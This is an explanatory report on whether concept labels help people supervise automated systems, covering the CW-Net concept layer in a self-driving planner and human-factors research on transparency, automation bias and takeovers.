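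People don't necessarily respond this way. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that most people answered alarms about as often as they expected them to be real. An operator at the loading bay who did this, choosing alarms at random, would answer only about eight of the 95 real ones. Labels could help such an operator choose better, provided the labels on real alarms look different from those on false ones.

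### A concept layer in a self-driving car

The best-known recent test of labels in a live system used CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network). Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. An earlier version of the paper, from 2024, describes the method in more detail but reports a different online study, so this report gives the year whenever it cites numbers from that version.

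CW-Net explains the *planner*, the part of the car's software that chooses a path. In the 2024 version, the planner generates 146 candidate paths. For each path $\tau_i$, it combines the path with a summary of the scene $h$ to make an embedding, and a final layer $R$ gives that embedding a score:

$$z_i = E(h, \tau_i), \qquad r_i = R(z_i)$$

The car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net inserts a concept classifier $C$ before the final layer and replaces that layer with a new one, $R'$:

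$$\hat{c}_i = C(z_i), \qquad r_i = R'(\hat{c}_i)$$

The new layer scores each path from concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and a screen shows the driver how strongly each concept is active. As in a labels-only concept bottleneck model, the scores depend only on these concepts, so the concepts are causally faithful. The researchers also built a simpler version that left the original planner in control and displayed the concepts as a side output, but it did not guarantee causal faithfulness.

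During training, the researchers left the earlier parts of the planner unchanged. They trained $C$ to match labels in the driving data and $R'$ to choose the path that the original planner would have chosen, with equal weight on both:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{trajectory}}\right)$$

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the size of the final training set as 130 million examples.

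The concepts therefore explain the car's decisions only while CW-Net is driving. In the 2024 version, the new layer chose the same path as the original planner in about 94% to 95% of test cases. An engineer who used the display to explain the original planner would face Rudin's objection that an explanatory model must sometimes differ from the black box.

Adding the concepts had little effect on how well the car drove. Momchil Tomov's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Motional's account of the work by one of its senior authors, puts the difference from leading planners at under 1%. The 2024 version compares CW-Net with the original planner in simulation. These are the shares of scenarios without a collision that was the car's fault:

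| Situation | Original planner | CW-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Slowing from high speed | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Starting from a stop | 80.3% | 80.7% |

This is good evidence that the concept layer did not harm this planner. But the planner was experimental, and the researchers chose it partly because it would do surprising things that needed explaining. It caused a collision in almost a fifth of its starts from a standstill, so it had less performance to lose than a production system would.

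### Three surprises on the test track

The researchers ran CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver on a private track. Three events there show how the display could change a driver's *mental model*, the driver's beliefs about how the car works and what it will do next.

In the first, the car stopped unexpectedly with parked cars nearby. The display pointed to the concept "close", which the 2024 version defines as within three metres of another vehicle. A driver who knew this could expect another stop in the next narrow gap, instead of looking for an obstacle on the road.

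The second was the phantom stopped vehicle. The driver thought the car was reacting to a traffic cone, but when the researchers tested this by removing the cone, the car still stopped. The display suggested a better hypothesis by showing "approaching stopped vehicle" as active when no vehicle was there. A driver who still blamed the cone would have expected the car to behave normally wherever there were no cones.

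In the most serious case, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the driver reasonably assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the "close to cyclist" concept was low. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner was choosing unsafe paths, and a backup braking system was overriding them.

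The driver became more cautious as soon as the display raised doubts, before the researchers had found the cause. A driver who saw only the car stopping safely would have had no reason for caution, and would have been slow to react if the backup system had later mishandled an approach to a cyclist.

CW-Net is evidence about explaining planning rather than perception. In these cases, the planner worked from a scene that other software had already divided into vehicles and other objects, and its failure to use the cyclist was not a failure to recognise one in an image. The labelled monitor at the loading bay has the harder task of deciding from pixels what to label "worker". CW-Net's results don't show whether a similar layer inside the score monitor could find useful concepts in raw video.

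The sample is also small, with only three events and no comparison group. The 2024 version mentions a fourth event, in which the car braked for no visible reason while "approaching stopped vehicle" was active. The researchers excluded it from their results because further analysis showed that the cause was a fault in the part of the planner that generates candidate paths, not the concept.

The researchers note that the explanation arguably led them to this fault, since they found it by following up on the display. Even so, a driver in the car would have drawn the wrong conclusion. CW-Net explains how the planner chooses among the available paths, and if they all involve braking, that choice isn't the reason the car brakes.

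### False concepts with real effects

The concepts on the display can be false even though they determine the car's path. The phantom vehicle is one example, and the 2024 version gives the classifier's precision and recall on held-out data:

| Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 73% | 93% |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 20% | 89% |
| Close to another vehicle | 10% | 81% |
| Close to pedestrian | 3% | 84% |
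| Close to cyclist | 0% | 42% |

Across all the concepts, average precision was 23% and average recall was 77%. The low precision is partly the base-rate problem again. A car is rarely close to a pedestrian, so even a modest false-report rate produces more false reports than real cases. MIT News says that training on such a large labelled dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but The Rundown AI says the published validation results still contain classification errors.

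A driver who treated "close to pedestrian" as a warning about the road would therefore have been wrong most of the time. The display is more useful as information about the planner. If "close to pedestrian" is active on an empty road, the driver can expect the car to behave as if someone were there.

The researchers made a similar argument in 2024. They wrote that if a planner can't tell red lights from green ones, a concept layer that also confuses them shows why the car fails to stop. This works because the final layer receives only the concepts. When "close to cyclist" is low, that concept can do little to keep the car away from the cyclist, whether the planner lacks the information or the classifier has failed to extract it. An engineer still has to find out which, because the two faults need different repairs.

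Concept leakage could weaken the argument. One set of eight concepts in the 2024 version consists of three directions, two speeds and three yes-or-no concepts about the surroundings. If the classifier gave a plain answer for each, choosing one direction and one speed, there would be only

$$3 \times 2 \times 2^3 = 48$$

possible descriptions for 146 candidate paths. Many paths would have the same description, and the final layer couldn't rank one above another. CW-Net nevertheless matched the original planner's choice about 94% of the time, so it was probably relying on the concepts' exact values. The value for "left", for example, might also encode the sharpness of a turn. The screen displays percentages, which preserves more detail than a yes or no, but a driver is unlikely to notice a difference of two points in the value for "left".

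### The online studies

The 2024 version includes an online study of 120 people, one of whom failed the attention checks. They watched videos of the three track events. One group read CW-Net's explanation of each event, and the other read only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Everyone then rated their agreement with the driver's original, mistaken explanation from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it.

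That is a large difference, but the test was easy, because people who had just read that the car was reacting to a stopped vehicle had an obvious reason to doubt that it was reacting to a cone. The study shows that they understood and believed the explanation, but not that they could predict what the car would do next.

The *Nature* version tests prediction directly. One of its online studies involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. A separate study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas to measure *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The researchers analysed answers from 99 people who passed attention checks. People shown the concepts predicted the car's behaviour significantly better than people shown information about its speed and steering, including during surprising events.

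Speed and steering information is a much fairer comparison than a sentence about human experts, because some of CW-Net's concepts describe the car's own movement, including five of the eight in the 2024 set (left, right, straight, slow and stopped). Someone who sees "stopped" at 90% can predict that the car will stop without understanding why. A stricter test would show only the concepts about the surroundings, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", to see whether people still predicted the car's behaviour better.

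A person drove the car during the Las Vegas recordings, so nobody in the study supervised a car acting on its planner's decisions. The participants also had no other task and no brake to press. Predicting that a car is about to stop in traffic could help a safety driver intervene, but the driver would still have to look at the screen at the right moment and then back at the road. On their project page, which The Rundown AI quoted in early September, the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner. They add that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a production display would have to avoid distracting them.

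### What transparency does to workload

Researchers in aviation, shipping and the military studied similar displays long before CW-Net. They call a system *transparent* if its operator can see what it is doing and why. The main worry is that extra information adds to *workload*, the mental effort a task requires, leaving less attention for the scene.

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments. They found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance without adding to workload, though results varied with the task, the type of system, and whether the extra information was part of the main display.

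Their favourable conclusion covers people who respond to a system's proposals and people who supervise systems they can direct, but not people who only monitor. A remote operator deciding whether to restart a forklift belongs to the first group. A shift manager who watches for alarms and has no other control is closer to those who only monitor, for whom the evidence is weaker.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, describes an experiment in which thirty people managed a group of unmanned vehicles with help from a program that recommended plans. They made better choices when the program displayed its reasoning and uncertainty, and they took no longer and reported no higher workload.

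The task was to choose between two plans, so the reasons were directly relevant to the choice. Labels would have a similar role at a loading bay when an operator decides whether to restart a stopped forklift. The label "pallet, in path of, forklift" gives the operator one specific thing to check.

In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Mica Endsley, who developed the standard account of situation awareness, separates two uses of such information. A transparent display helps people understand what a system is doing now and what it will do next. An explanation of why the system did something helps them build a mental model for later. The cyclist case fits this distinction well. The display was of little use during the first stop, when the backup system had already braked, but the driver was more careful at the next one.

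A site could therefore get some of the benefit of labels without asking anyone to read them during an emergency. Operators could review the previous day's alarms at the start of a shift and learn, for example, that the monitor often classifies coats as workers and rarely detects people who are crouching. This knowledge would make their responses faster without adding anything to the live screen, but it would go out of date whenever the supplier retrained the network.

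### When information makes supervision worse

Explanations can help people catch a system's mistakes, but too much detail can reduce that benefit. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Julia Wright and colleagues had people guide a simulated convoy while watching for threats and answering messages. A program suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. People who saw the program's reasons followed fewer of the wrong suggestions than people who saw no reasons. When the reasons included more detail, performance fell and people followed more of the wrong suggestions.

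The participants did several tasks at once, as live operators usually do, so this finding is a more relevant warning than a result from people judging photographs one at a time. It is a reason for a live monitor to display only the labels that set off the alarm.

The content of a message also matters. *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested spoken messages in a driving simulator where the car sometimes braked by itself to avoid an obstacle. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as braking, drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason, such as an obstacle ahead, drove better, and people preferred this message. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but felt worse.

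A label such as "forklift, state, moving" resembles the first kind of message, since the operator can usually see that the forklift is moving, while "worker, behind, forklift" is more like the second. The safest version in the study was not the most pleasant, so a site shouldn't choose a display by asking operators which one they like.

Automation bias is hard to remove by giving people better information. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with accurate instruments. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, people with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most people followed it even though the instruments contradicted it.

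The aid's users had all the information they needed in front of them and stopped checking it. An operator with a live view of the loading bay could do the same. If the list of labels has been right all week, the operator may take an empty list as proof that the bay is empty.

Isabella Gegoff and colleagues (2024) tested whether transparency helps with this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. People chose vehicles for missions with advice from a program that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. With a more transparent display, they made faster and more accurate decisions and reported less workload. Transparency also stopped people from rejecting too much good advice from the less reliable program, but not from accepting too much bad advice from the more reliable one.

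This matters for the loading bay because a site would only install a monitor that worked well. The operator would then be in the second situation, with a system that is usually right and a display that makes it easy to agree. Most alarms, however, are false, so the danger with them is that the operator rejects a real one. Transparency did help people accept good advice from an unreliable program, so labels may help operators more when they are deciding whether to believe an alarm than when they should be questioning the absence of one.

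False labels can also make people trust a system less than it deserves. In an experiment with simulated drives, people rated a car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, although the driving was identical. With CW-Net's precision in 2024, a passenger would have seen such errors constantly. Labels are also less useful to passengers than to safety drivers, because a passenger who learns that the planner has registered a nonexistent vehicle may worry but be unable to respond.

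### Taking over

A *takeover* is the moment when a person resumes control of an automated machine. It is prompted if the machine detects a problem and signals the person to take over, and unprompted if the person has to notice a problem that the machine has missed. Labels are easiest to use in a prompted takeover, when the machine can display a reason that affects how the person should respond, such as "sensor blocked" or "person in path".

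Unprompted takeovers are more dangerous, and labels help with them only if the operator compares the display with the scene. If the network misses a worker, no alarm sounds and no label appears. An operator who happens to look at both the video and the list might notice that the worker is missing from the list. Drawing the labels on the video would make this easier, because a worker without a box would stand out among workers with boxes. But the operator would still have to be looking, and the drivers who hit an object in plain view show that looking may not be enough.

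Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee a takeover either. In a driving-simulator experiment, cyberattacks disrupted the car or the road's equipment. Most people noticed the attacks, but only about half took control, and during one attack nobody did. A display that improves situation awareness may therefore improve safety less than it improves questionnaire scores. Telling operators in advance which labels require action would help, for example that they must stop the forklift whenever the video shows a person without a box around them.

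People can also take over when they shouldn't. If a car swerves around an obstacle that the driver hasn't seen, the driver may grab the wheel in alarm and could steer back towards it. A label that identifies the obstacle could prevent this, but a false label could lead the driver not to intervene when the car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there.

A site could measure the overall effect by staging a surprise with a dummy worker and recording how many operators stop the forklift in time. Each operator could take part only once, because anyone who had been through one staged emergency would be watching for the next. Suppose that 70% of operators succeed with the score alone and that labels would raise this to 85%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

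$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{(0.85 - 0.70)^2} \approx 118 \text{ operators}$$

Few sites employ 236 operators, so several would have to share the trial. They would also need to stage some surprises in which the monitor mislabels or misses the dummy, because wrong labels may delay operators even if correct ones help.
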